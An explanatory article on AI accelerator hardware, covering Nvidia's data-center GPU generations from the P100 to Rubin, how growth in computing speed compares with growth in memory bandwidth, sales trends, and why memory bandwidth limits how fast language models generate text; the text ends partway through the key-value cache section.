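# What sets the pace of AI accelerator generations and memory bandwidth gains

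## What is an AI accelerator, and what changes from one generation to the next?

An AI accelerator is a chip that speeds up the arithmetic used in artificial intelligence, most of which is multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. A laptop's main processor works through varied instructions a few at a time, while an accelerator is less versatile but does thousands of identical multiplications at once. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw video games. Others, such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), were designed for AI from the start. Companies now buy accelerators mainly to train and run large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and its competitors.

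Nvidia, the American market leader, and its main rivals now release a new design roughly once a year (Patel and Singh, 2026, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*). Each generation computes much faster than the last. The speed of the memory that feeds the chip improves more slowly, though it is often what matters most for LLMs. The questions of what sets these two rates of improvement, and how much of each is due to demand for LLMs, concern a fairly small set of parts and a few datasheet figures.

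### The parts, from the inside out

The smallest working part of an Nvidia data-center GPU is a core that multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces this design to 2006. Engineers count the multiplication and the addition as two operations, and the core does both in one clock tick. The P100 of 2016 has 3,584 cores. Nvidia gives its speed as 10.6 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers, which implies a clock of about 1.48 billion ticks per second (3,584 × 2 × 1.48 billion ≈ 10.6 trillion).

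The unit of computing speed is the floating-point operation per second (FLOP/s). Floating-point is a computer's version of scientific notation. A trillion FLOP/s is a teraFLOP/s (TFLOP/s), and a thousand trillion is a petaFLOP/s (PFLOP/s).

Nvidia arranges the cores in groups called "streaming multiprocessors". Within a group, cores apply one instruction to many pieces of data at the same time. Since 2017 each group has also held matrix units, which Nvidia calls Tensor Cores. The first version multiplied two 4×4 matrices and added a third in a single clock tick, which takes 64 multiply-and-add steps. The V100, the chip that introduced Tensor Cores, has 640 of them. Counting each multiply-and-add as two operations, at about 1.53 billion ticks per second they reach 640 × 64 × 2 × 1.53 billion, or 125 TFLOP/s, the figure Nvidia advertises. The same chip's 5,120 ordinary cores reach 15.7 TFLOP/s,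 though they work on longer numbers. Later Tensor Cores process bigger matrices per tick, and nearly all the headline speeds of the past decade are Tensor Core speeds.

Several layers of on-chip memory surround the arithmetic units. Each group of units has its own registers and a small cache, and all the groups share a larger cache, which holds 50 megabytes on the H100 of 2022. An LLM's data runs to many gigabytes, so most of it has to be stored off the chip, and fetching it takes a lot of energy. Patel and Singh put one 64-bit read from off-chip memory at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, against a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation. Those values come from an older manufacturing process and are accurate only to within an order of magnitude, but the ratio is in the hundreds, so the read would still take much more energy even if the ratio were ten times too high.

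The off-chip memory sits beside the processor in the same package. In data-center models it is usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies (single pieces of silicon) joined to the processor by a very wide connection. Nvidia first used HBM in a data-center GPU with the P100. Its gaming and workstation cards still use GDDR, a cheaper, slower graphics memory.

The processor can consist of more than one die. The machines that print chips can expose only a limited area at a time, and Nvidia's designs had been near that limit for years. Since its Blackwell generation of 2024, the company has therefore joined two dies to make one GPU. Rubin, its 2026 generation, has two dies, 224 groups of cores and 896 Tensor Cores, according to Nvidia's account of the architecture.

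The last part of an accelerator is its links to other chips. NVLink, Nvidia's link between GPUs, carries 3 terabytes per second (TB/s) for each Rubin GPU, counting both directions, according to Nvidia's current product page. Rubin's HBM delivers 19.2 TB/s. PCIe, the standard connection to the rest of the computer, carries about 0.25 TB/s. Data therefore moves more slowly with each step away from the arithmetic units, and designers of AI software spend much of their effort keeping it close to them.

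### What the numbers on a datasheet mean

A speed in FLOP/s means little without its number format, which is how many bits the chip uses to store each number. According to Epoch AI, a research group with a database of more than 180 accelerators, more bits give more precision but take more storage and computing, and AI developers have been moving towards fewer. On the P100, halving the bits doubles the speed, from 5.3 TFLOP/s on 64-bit numbers (FP64) to 10.6 on 32-bit (FP32) and 21.2 on 16-bit (FP16). On newer chips, the gain depends on how the designers divided the chip's silicon among formats. Rubin does 4 PFLOP/s in FP16 but 17.5 in FP8, more than four times as much for half the bits, and only 0.033 in FP64, the format that much scientific simulation needs.

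Advertised speeds can also depend on sparsity. Since 2020, Nvidia's Tensor Cores have had a mode for matrices in which at least two of every four neighboring numbers are zero. The hardware skips the zeros, which typically doubles the advertised speed. Many matrices in real models don't have that pattern, so the "dense" figure, which assumes no skipping, is safer to use. Nvidia lists 36 PFLOP/s of FP16 for a server with eight B200 GPUs, but says in a footnote that this is the sparse figure. The dense speed is half that, 18 PFLOP/s, or 2.25 PFLOP/s per GPU.

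Comparing chips at different precisions, or sparse throughput with dense, can greatly exaggerate growth. Rubin's best-known figure is 50 PFLOP/s, in FP4 with sparsity. That is almost 2,400 times the P100's 21.2 TFLOP/s, which is for dense FP16. When both chips are measured in dense FP16, the gain is about 190 times.

All of these speeds are peaks, which assume that every unit does useful work on every tick. In any real program, units spend some ticks waiting for data from memory, results from other GPUs, or an earlier step to finish. Patel and Singh report that GPUs run at only a fraction of their nominal speed while an LLM is writing its answer. Bandwidth also has a peak and an achieved value, and Nvidia concedes in its account of Rubin that the achieved value matters more for generating answers.

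Comparisons of whole systems better reflect the performance a buyer will get, though vendors choose the conditions. Nvidia advertises that its eight-GPU Rubin server has ten times the text output of the B200 equivalent. According to the small print, this figure is a projection that compares sparse FP4 on Rubin with dense FP4 on the B200.

Memory also has two measures, which people often confuse. Capacity is how many bytes the memory can hold, and bandwidth is how many bytes per second can move between it and the processor.

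Memory capacity determines whether an LLM fits on an accelerator. Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, has 70 billion weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Each weight takes two bytes in FP16, so the weights alone fill 140 gigabytes (GB). That is too much for one H100 with 80 GB and barely fits on an H200 with 141 GB, leaving almost no room for the text being processed. Memory bandwidth determines how quickly the weights can reach the arithmetic units, which they must do repeatedly as the model generates its answer piece by piece.

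Dividing a chip's memory capacity by its bandwidth gives the time it needs to read its whole memory once. The P100 takes about 22 milliseconds, the B300 of 2025 about 37, and Rubin 15. The time rose between the P100 and the B300 because capacity grew faster than bandwidth, then fell with Rubin because bandwidth rose sharply while capacity stayed the same.

Power is the maximum draw, in watts, that the cooling and electricity supply must handle. Manufacturers often let customers lower this limit, and the same GPU can have a higher limit in a liquid-cooled rack than in an air-cooled server.

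### Nvidia's generations since 2016

The table covers the versions that Nvidia sells for large servers. Each year is when Nvidia announced the product, and volume shipments often began some months later. All speeds are for dense FP16, using Tensor Cores on chips that have them.

| GPU | Year | Memory type | Capacity | Bandwidth | Dense FP16 speed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | HBM2 | 16 GB | 0.73 TB/s | 21 TFLOP/s | 300 W |
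| V100 | 2017 | HBM2 | 16 GB, later 32 GB | 0.90 TB/s | 125 TFLOP/s | 300 W |
| A100 | 2020 | HBM2, later HBM2e | 40 GB, later 80 GB | 1.6 TB/s, later 2.0 TB/s | 312 TFLOP/s | 400 W |
| H100 | 2022 | HBM3 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 989 TFLOP/s | 700 W |
| H200 | 2023 | HBM3e | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 989 TFLOP/s | 700 W |
| B200 | 2024 | HBM3e | 180 GB | 8.0 TB/s | 2,250 TFLOP/s | 1,000 W |
| B300 | 2025 | HBM3e | 288 GB | about 7.8 TB/s | 2,250 TFLOP/s | 1,100 W |
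| Rubin | 2026 | HBM4 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 4,000 TFLOP/s | 1,800–2,300 W |

Some of these entries are less certain than they look in a table. Specifications can change after launch. Nvidia's *Tesla V100 Data Sheet* (2017) lists 120 TFLOP/s, while the later sheet lists 125. For the B200 and B300, Nvidia mostly publishes totals for eight GPUs, so several figures are those totals divided by eight. Nvidia lists 64 TB/s for eight B200s (Nvidia, 2026) and 62 TB/s for eight B300s, but these totals are rounded, and the two chips have practically the same bandwidth. The B200's memory capacity and 1,000 W limit are per-GPU figures from Nvidia's *HGX B200 PCF Summary*.

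*NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture Solutions* (2025), from Supermicro, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips, specifies that the B300 has 288 GB of physical memory. Nvidia lists a total of 2.1 TB for eight B300s, or a little over 260 GB each, which is presumably the amount software can use. The 1,100 W figure comes from another Supermicro brochure.

Rubin is the least settled row. Nvidia advertised 22 TB/s for most of 2026. *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (Amir, 2026) reported that Nvidia edited the specification in late October because the final memory and NVLink speeds had fallen short of the targets. The 19.2 TB/s figure applies to the version for Nvidia's 72-GPU rack. The eight-GPU server's figures fell further. *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, a Hungarian report published by PCWPlus in early November, lists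 2 TB of memory and 130 TB/s of bandwidth for the whole server, or roughly 250 GB and 16 TB/s per GPU.

In its June 2026 datasheet, Nvidia assumes 1,800 W of power per GPU in a four-GPU system. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* gives a rating of 2,300 W.

With those cautions, dense FP16 speed rose about 190 times over ten years, bandwidth 26 times, capacity 18 times and power six to eight times. But generations differ in what they improve. The V100 was almost six times as fast as the P100 in FP16 because of its new matrix units, but it had only about a fifth more bandwidth, the same power limit and, at first, the same memory capacity. With the H200, Nvidia kept the H100's arithmetic speed and power and improved only the memory, adding three quarters more capacity and over 40 percent more bandwidth. The H200 is plainly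 the better chip for running LLMs, but measuring progress in FLOP/s alone would show no advance that year.

A new accelerator can also be slower than its predecessor at some kinds of arithmetic, as the B300 is. It matches the B200's FP16 speed, has 60 percent more memory, and is 50 percent faster at dense FP4. To make room for these gains, Nvidia nearly removed support for two formats that LLMs had less use for. Across eight chips, FP64 speed fell from 296 to 10 TFLOP/s, and 8-bit integer speed fell from 72 to 3 quadrillion operations per second. Rubin restored some of the FP64 speed, but its large gain was in memory bandwidth, which is about two and a half times the B300's. That gain came from a new memory standard whose connection to the processor is twice as wide.

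Customers also increasingly buy GPUs as part of larger systems. The Vera Rubin NVL72 rack links 72 Rubin GPUs so that software can treat them as one large accelerator, with a combined 20.7 TB of HBM and 1,400 TB/s of bandwidth. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, Nvidia quoted specifications for an entire 100-megawatt data center, which it said would hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs. That is 2,500 W per GPU, including each GPU's share of the power for everything else on the site. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) suggests that Nvidia presented figures for a whole data center partly to set itself apart from competitors that may have a fast chip but not a reliable system around it.

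### Who makes accelerators

GPUs bring in an estimated 80 percent of accelerator revenue, and Patel and Singh cite a projection that Nvidia alone will hold 70 to 75 percent of the market through the decade. AMD, with its Instinct line, is the closest competitor in GPUs. Its MI355X, launched in June 2025, has 288 GB of HBM3e and 8 TB/s of bandwidth, matching the B300. AMD said then that its next series, the MI400, would have 432 GB of HBM4 and 19.6 TB/s. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared each vendor's best data-center GPU year by year and found that Nvidia's performance lead was shrinking, though not by enough to change the market much.

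The large cloud companies design their own chips, mainly for their data centers and the customers who rent them. Google released Ironwood, its seventh generation of TPU, in November 2025. A month later, Amazon began shipping Trainium3, its first AI chip made on a 3-nanometer process. Smaller firms have tried more radical layouts. Cerebras makes a single processor out of a whole silicon wafer, and Groq's chips keep a model's weights in on-chip memory instead of HBM. Nvidia now sells racks of Groq processors to run alongside Rubin.

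## How fast have computing speed and memory bandwidth grown?

The FP16 speed of Nvidia's data-center GPUs doubled about every 1.4 years between 2007 and 2025, while their memory bandwidth took about 3.4 years to double. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated both rates from the specifications of 102 GPUs. Other researchers' estimates of growth in computing speed range from 23 to 73 percent a year, mainly because they defined computing speed differently and covered different chips. Estimates for bandwidth are closer together, from 19 to 30 percent a year, and in every study that measured both, bandwidth grew more slowly than computing speed.

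All these rates are per chip. The total capacity the industry ships has grown much faster because companies have also bought many more chips, and at higher prices.

### Nvidia's GPUs from 2007 to 2025

Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted each specification with a curve of constant yearly growth, Y = αe^(βt), where t is the year, α sets the starting level and β sets the growth rate. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line with slope β, which ordinary least-squares regression can estimate. For FP16 speed, β is about 0.484, which gives yearly growth of 62.3 percent (e^0.484 − 1) and a doubling time of 1.43 years (ln 2 ÷ 0.484).

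They did this for two samples. The larger one includes all 102 GPUs and weights them equally, so a small 60-watt card influences the trend as much as a flagship does. The smaller one includes only the top performer of each year, 18 GPUs in all. The researchers ranked GPUs by the average of their FP16, FP32 and FP64 speeds and kept only models with a published launch price. Because the ranking uses only arithmetic speed, the 18 don't include the H200, which improved only the memory.

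| Measure | Yearly growth, all GPUs | Doubling time | Yearly growth, best GPU of each year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 62.3% | 1.4 years | 68.7% | 1.3 years |
| FP32 speed | 51.4% | 1.7 years | 57.8% | 1.5 years |
| Memory capacity | 23.4% | 3.3 years | 29.8% | 2.7 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% | 3.4 years | 29.6% | 2.7 years |
| Launch price | 14.8% | 5.0 years | 22.7% | 3.4 years |
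| Power limit | 4.6% | 15 years | 8.6% | 8.5 years |
| FP16 speed per dollar | 40.8% | 2.0 years | about 37.5% | 2.2 years |
| Bandwidth per dollar | 7.8% | 9 years | 5.6% | 13 years |

The speeds are for dense matrices. Counting sparsity would add roughly ten percentage points to the full sample's FP16 and FP32 growth rates. The best GPUs' growth rate of 68.7 percent is only a little below that of Intel's desktop processors in the late 1990s, when ordinary computer chips were improving fastest.

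Some of these trends fit the data much better than others. R², the usual measure of fit, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect fit. Among the best GPUs it is 0.98 for both FP16 speed and bandwidth. In the full sample it is 0.91 for FP16 speed but 0.73 for bandwidth, because in any given year Nvidia sold some GPUs with HBM and others with much slower graphics memory. For power it is only 0.16. Sixty of the 102 GPUs have limits between 200 and 300 watts, about the most a standard plug-in card can draw, so knowing a GPU's year hardly helps predict its power limit.

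For the GPUs in their FP16 series that came before Nvidia's P100 of 2016, Del Sozzo and colleagues used FP32 speeds, because those GPUs had no hardware for 16-bit arithmetic and software had to imitate it on the 32-bit units. From 2017 they used Tensor Core speeds. The series is a reasonable record of the fastest speed available to someone who could use 16-bit numbers, but its trend includes the switches to shorter numbers in 2016 and to matrix units in 2017, as well as the improvement of each kind of arithmetic.

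Prices are the weakest part of the data. Nvidia doesn't usually announce an official price for its top GPUs, and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues found launch prices for only 68 of the 102 models, ranging from $1,300 to $55,000, and did not adjust them for inflation. The exact rates may be inaccurate, but only very large errors could hide an increase of that size.

Rising prices have offset most of the gain in bandwidth. Among the best GPUs, bandwidth rose 29.6 percent a year and price rose 22.7 percent, so bandwidth per dollar rose only 5.6 percent a year (1.296 ÷ 1.227 = 1.056). Across all models in the full sample with known prices, it rose 7.8 percent a year. At that rate, bandwidth per dollar would slightly more than double in ten years. The corresponding growth in FP16 speed per dollar, 40.8 percent a year, would multiply it about 30 times over the same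 period.

Power limits rose more slowly than prices, so performance per watt improved faster than performance per dollar. Among the best GPUs, bandwidth per watt grew 19.4 percent a year and FP16 speed per watt grew 55.4 percent. These rates are calculated from datasheet figures, and Nvidia bases its peak speeds on a clock rate that a chip can hold only for a limited time before it overheats.

Other companies' GPUs would probably show a similar bandwidth trend. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that AMD's best models have had about as much memory bandwidth as Nvidia's in most years, because both companies use the same kind of memory.

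### Why other studies found different rates

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covers 47 accelerators that researchers commonly used for machine learning between 2010 and 2023. Their FP32 speed doubled every 2.3 years, while their memory capacity and bandwidth each doubled about every four years. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that over 20 years, the peak computing speed of server hardware grew by a factor of 3.0 every two years and memory bandwidth by a factor of 1.6. The bandwidth of connections between chips grew by a factor of 1.4 every two years, or 18 percent a year.

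Converting everything to yearly rates makes the differences easier to see. The last column shows how fast computing speed pulled away from bandwidth.

| Source | Hardware | Speed measured | Computing speed, per year | Memory bandwidth, per year | Speed relative to bandwidth, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gholami and colleagues | Servers, over 20 years from the late 1990s | Peak FLOP/s | 73% | 26% | 37% |
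| Epoch AI, 2023 | 47 accelerators, 2010–2023 | FP32, without matrix units | 35% | 19% | 14% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, all GPUs | 102 Nvidia GPUs, 2007–2025 | FP16, with FP32 before 2016 | 62% | 23% | 32% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, best GPUs | 18 Nvidia GPUs, 2007–2025 | FP16, with FP32 before 2016 | 69% | 30% | 30% |

Most of the disagreement about computing speed comes from how researchers treat number formats and matrix units. Epoch AI kept FP32 on ordinary cores separate from the matrix units. It had only eight accelerators with 16-bit matrix units, too few to estimate a trend, so it reported them as a one-off gain. On average, they ran about eight times as fast as ordinary FP32 on the same chip. Epoch AI later estimated growth of 36 percent a year for 16-bit arithmetic, again with matrix units in a separate series. Format alone therefore can't explain the gap with Del Sozzo and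 colleagues' 62 percent. Whether the series switches to matrix units when they appear matters at least as much.

Growth can be checked roughly by comparing the first and last GPUs in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, the C870 of 2007 and the B300. The C870 had an FP32 speed of 0.35 TFLOP/s. Epoch AI lists 80 TFLOP/s for ordinary FP32 on Blackwell Ultra, the design used in the B300. Speed therefore grew about 35 percent a year over 18 years, the same rate as in Epoch AI's 2023 study. Using the FP16 speed of the B300's matrix units instead, 2,250 TFLOP/s, gives growth of 63 percent a year. That speed is 28 times the B300's FP32 speed, and spreading this factor over 18 years accounts for the whole difference between the two growth rates.

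Del Sozzo and colleagues defend combining the two kinds of unit because the units compete for space on the same chip. Nvidia can give up one kind to fit more of the other, as it did with the B300. The argument is good, and the combined rate better reflects what AI developers gained, since they use the matrix units. But it is a worse guide to future growth because it includes the one-time gain from introducing those units. From the V100 to Rubin, which both have matrix units, dense FP16 speed rose 32-fold in nine years, or 47 percent a year.

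The highest rate, Gholami and colleagues' 73 percent, includes an even larger change in the kind of hardware. Their series starts with the R10000, a general-purpose processor that Yann LeCun's team used in 1998 to train LeNet-5, an early neural network for reading handwritten digits. The series therefore counts the move from general-purpose processors to GPUs as growth, and apparently the move to shorter numbers too. Over 20 years, computing speed in the series rose 60,000-fold and memory bandwidth 100-fold.

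Nvidia's favorite comparison gives the most extreme growth rate. Known as Huang's law after the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, it compares FP16 performance on the P100 with sparse FP4 performance on the B200, a gain of about 1,000 times in eight years, or 138 percent a year. As Del Sozzo and colleagues point out, designers can't shorten number formats indefinitely, so this rate can't continue by the same means.

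The measured growth rate also depends on which chips are included. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe a study by the economist Martin Baily and coauthors, who used a database with laptop, desktop and workstation GPUs alongside data-center models. Baily's team found that computing speed grew 23 percent a year, measured in FP32 without matrix units.

Bandwidth does not depend on number format, so the remaining differences must come from the sample or the period. Epoch AI's sample includes gaming cards such as the GeForce RTX 4070, which have slower graphics memory, and it ends in 2023, before the H200 and Blackwell. The earlier end date matters little, because bandwidth in Nvidia's top GPUs had already grown by 29 percent a year from the C870, at 77 GB/s, to the H100 of 2022, at 3.35 TB/s. The mix of chips is therefore the likelier reason for Epoch AI's lower figure. Its estimate is also imprecise,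 with a range of three to five years for the doubling time, or 15 to 26 percent growth a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues' rate for all GPUs falls within that range, but their rate for the best GPUs does not.

None of these trends includes Rubin, which would raise the growth rate for bandwidth. One more year of growth at 29.6 percent would have taken the B300's 7.8 TB/s to about 10 TB/s, but Rubin has 19.2 TB/s. Bandwidth grew 30 percent a year from the P100 to the B300, but 39 percent a year from the P100 to Rubin. A single generation can change a ten-year average that much because there are so few generations in that time and each brings a large increase.

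Rubin also makes it harder to say whether computing speed or memory bandwidth is growing faster. Its bandwidth is about 2.5 times the B300's, while its dense FP16 speed is only 1.8 times as high, so bandwidth grew faster by that measure. In FP8, however, speed rose nearly fourfold, from 4.5 to 17.5 PFLOP/s, outpacing bandwidth. Del Sozzo and colleagues left the shorter formats out of their trends, reasoning that halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, which would let FP16 represent the rest. They noted the B300's FP4 speed, about three times its FP8 speed, as an exception. Rubin is another, and FP16 may no longer be a reliable guide to how quickly these chips are improving at AI work.

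### Better chips and more chips

Trends in specifications give equal weight to a GPU that sold a few thousand units and one that sold a million. Sales figures show how much capacity customers received. Epoch AI estimates that the accelerators shipped since 2022 have a combined memory bandwidth of 70 million TB/s, and that this total has grown by a factor of 4.1 per year.

Epoch AI calculated total memory bandwidth by multiplying estimated quarterly shipments from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei by the bandwidth of each chip. Nvidia's Hopper generation was the hardest to estimate because the company's accounts combine the H100 and the H200. Epoch AI modeled the shift from the H100 to the H200 as an S-shaped curve, using six pieces of public evidence such as analysts' reports and export rules. It put the H200's share at about 5 percent of Hopper shipments in the second quarter of 2024,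 55 percent by the end of that year and 85 percent in early 2025. Different assumptions about which versions of each chip sold best give totals of 68 to 75 million TB/s and growth of 4.0 to 4.5 times a year.

Total bandwidth grew by a factor of 4.1 a year. No chip design has improved nearly that fast, so most of the growth must come from selling more chips. If average bandwidth per chip had grown 29.6 percent a year, the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues measured for the best GPUs, the number of chips would have had to grow by a factor of about 3.2 a year (4.1 ÷ 1.296).

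Unit sales allow a more direct estimate. Epoch AI publishes quarterly figures by chip, which it infers from company accounts and analysts' reports. Its figures for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin only in 2024, and adding them partway through the series would look like growth, so it is safer to use Nvidia alone. The table below assumes 2.0 TB/s for the A100 and its Chinese version, 3.35 for the H100 and its Chinese version, 4.8 for the H200, 8.0 for the B200 and 7.8 for the B300. It also assumes 4.0 TB/s for the H20, a later chip for the Chinese market, and Epoch AI's mix of H100s and H200s.

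| | Running total, early 2022 to October 2025 | Quarterly sales, third quarter of 2022 to third quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total bandwidth, growth per year | 4.1 times | 2.6 times |
| Number of GPUs, growth per year | 3.2 times | 1.7 times |
| Average bandwidth per GPU, growth per year | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| Share of growth due to the number of GPUs | 83% | 54% |

Nvidia's running total of memory bandwidth grew at the same rate as Epoch AI's total for all five companies. This growth is the growth in the number of GPUs multiplied by the growth in bandwidth per GPU, so each factor's share is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total growth. The running total grew by a factor of 4.08 and the number of GPUs by a factor of 3.21, so the number of GPUs accounts for ln 3.21 ÷ ln 4.08, or 83 percent, of the growth.

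Some of the 4.1-fold increase comes from when the count began, because the running total leaves out everything sold before 2022. Nvidia sold about 148,000 A100s in the first quarter of 2022, for which the data are slightly incomplete, and between 174,000 and 226,000 GPUs in each of the next three quarters. Quarterly sales were hardly growing, but the running total rose fivefold in nine months, from 148,000 to 769,000.

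Quarterly sales avoid this problem, and by that measure better chips account for nearly half the growth and higher sales volume for the rest. The average Nvidia GPU sold had about 2.0 TB/s of bandwidth in the third quarter of 2022 and 7.4 TB/s three years later. The number sold per quarter rose from about 221,000 to just over a million. These dates could favor better chips, because they run from just before H100 sales took off to after Blackwell had taken over. Starting a year later, when the H100 was already dominant, changes the volume share only slightly, to 52 percent. Epoch AI's sales estimates are also uncertain, and varying the 2022 figure across its 90 percent range moves the volume share between 50 and 58 percent.

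The same caution applies to comparing bandwidth with computing speed. Epoch AI found that the computing power sold each quarter grew 3.3 times a year between 2022 and 2025. That rate is for quarterly sales, while the 4.1 times for bandwidth is for a running total, so the difference doesn't show that bandwidth grew faster than computing power.

Unit counts also leave out the rising price of each unit. At Epoch AI's estimated prices, customers spent about $2.7 billion on these Nvidia GPUs in the third quarter of 2022 and $39.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025, over 14 times as much. The bandwidth they bought rose 17-fold. Nvidia's chips got much better at moving data, but their prices rose nearly as much, so the price of each TB/s fell only from about $6,100 to $5,100. That is about 6 percent a year, in line with Del Sozzo and colleagues' slower estimate. By the same logarithmic method,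 higher spending accounts for 94 percent of the growth in bandwidth sold.

The price of bandwidth rose and fell from one accelerator to the next. An A100 at $12,000 cost $6,000 per TB/s. The H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, or $9,000 per TB/s, which made each unit of bandwidth 50% more expensive than on the A100. The B200, at $37,000, lowered the price to about $4,600 per TB/s, and the B300, at $43,000 for practically the same bandwidth, raised it to $5,500.

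Arithmetic became cheaper much faster. Epoch AI divided the total computing performance of all chips sold each quarter by the money spent on them, adjusting for inflation. To compare number formats fairly, it multiplied operations per second by the number of bits in each number. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew about 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent range of 36 to 66 percent. Without the inflation adjustment, the rate was 45 percent, close to the 40.8 percent that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for FP16 in their full sample.

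That average also combines two very different growth rates. Performance per dollar rose only about 6 percent a year until mid-2024, while the H100 and H200 dominated sales, then roughly doubled each year as customers switched to Blackwell. Because the data cover three years and one major changeover, 49 percent is better read as a description of that period than as a settled rate.

The figure also depends on how Epoch AI priced the chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves. It used what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. This leaves out the profit an outside buyer would have to cover, so their chips look cheaper than Nvidia's. Nvidia's larger share of spending limits the effect on the average.

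Epoch AI calculates that a GB300, the version of the B300 that Nvidia pairs with its own central processor, costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation as a P100 did in 2016 and has roughly 200 times the performance. A dollar therefore buys about 37 times as much computing as it did nine years earlier. The GB300 has only about 11 times the memory bandwidth of the P100, so a dollar buys about twice as much bandwidth.

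Growth in the total computing power sold each quarter has slowed since 2023. According to Epoch AI, it grew roughly sixfold that year, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of its July 2026 quarter.

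Capacity for running AI models may be growing faster than these totals. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page gives a November 2026 estimate based on a new index of how much work the chips can do for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. The index accounts for memory and the connections between chips as well as FLOP/s. By that index, capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

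## Why does memory bandwidth limit the speed of a language model?

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every token, the chip has to read nearly all the weights it uses from memory, but it does only two operations with each weight, a multiplication and an addition. Current accelerators can do hundreds of operations in the time they take to read one byte. When a model serves a single user, the arithmetic units are therefore idle nearly all the time, and the speed of the answer depends on how fast the memory can deliver the weights.

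When a system serves many users together, they share each read of the model's weights from memory, so bandwidth matters less. The size of this effect depends mostly on how long the users' texts are.

### Operations per byte

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program does for each byte it moves from memory. Generating a token for one user takes two operations per weight, so its intensity is 2 if each weight uses one byte (FP8) and 1 if each uses two (FP16).

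Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, turned this ratio into a speed limit for any program on any chip:

attainable speed = the lesser of peak speed and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Plotted against intensity, the limit rises in a straight line and then stays flat. Programs under the slope are memory-bound, meaning that faster memory raises their limit but faster arithmetic does not. Programs under the flat part are compute-bound, and the reverse is true. The two parts meet at the ridge point, where intensity equals peak arithmetic speed divided by memory bandwidth.

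Williams and colleagues compared two AMD processors that fit the same socket and so had the same memory bandwidth. The newer one, the Opteron X4, had a little over four times the peak speed of the X2, which moved the ridge point from 1.0 to 4.4 operations per byte. A program that performs 1 operation per byte gained nothing from the higher peak speed.

The ridge point has also risen on accelerators. In dense FP16, it was about 29 operations per byte on the P100, 139 on the V100 and 295 on the H100. The H200's faster memory lowered it to 206, the B200 raised it to 281, and Rubin lowered it to 208. Generating text for one user takes 1 operation per byte in FP16, which is far below the ridge point on all of these chips, so its speed limit rose only as fast as bandwidth between the P100 and Rubin. Shorter number formats also speed up memory-bound work, because each weight takes fewer bytes to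 read.

### A worked example

For example, a model might use 100 billion weights for each token and store each in 8 bits. Suppose it runs on a chip with 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth and a dense FP8 speed of 4,500 TFLOP/s, which is roughly a B200.

Each decoding step generates one token per user and reads 100 GB from memory. At 8 TB/s, that takes 12.5 milliseconds, so a single user gets at most 80 tokens a second. Each token takes 200 billion operations, and the chip can do 4,500 trillion operations a second, enough for 22,500 tokens. With one user, it therefore uses less than 0.4 percent of its arithmetic capacity.

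Companies get around this by batching, or handling many requests in the same step. The chip reads each weight once and applies it to every request in the batch. Reading still takes 12.5 milliseconds, while the time for arithmetic grows with the number of requests. The two times are equal at 22,500 ÷ 80, or about 280 requests.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the general form. For a model with N weights of p bytes each, a batch of b requests, bandwidth B and computing speed C, a step takes the greater of two times:

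reading time = pN ÷ B

arithmetic time = 2Nb ÷ C

This assumes that the chip fetches the next weights while it computes with the last ones. Setting the fetch time equal to the compute time gives a break-even batch of pC ÷ 2B. Model size cancels out, so the break-even point depends only on the chip and the number format. Each extra request adds almost no time to a step until the batch reaches that point. After that, extra requests make every step longer, and the cost per token stops falling.

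The calculation is too optimistic for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) profiled four models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B, which sends each token to 8 of 128 groups of weights, called experts. Different requests need different experts, so a batch of 16 requests can make the chip read all 128. Each expert is then used by an average of one request in 16, so the experts need about 16 times as many requests to reach the same arithmetic intensity as weights that every token uses.

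### The key-value cache

The model also takes account of all the earlier text through attention, a mechanism that compares the newest token with every earlier one. To avoid recomputing the earlier tokens each time, the software stores two sets of numbers for each of them, called keys and values. This key-value cache grows with the text, and the chip reads all of it again for every new token. All requests in a batch share the weights, but each normally has its own cache.

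For one request, Patel and Singh give the cache's size as:

bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

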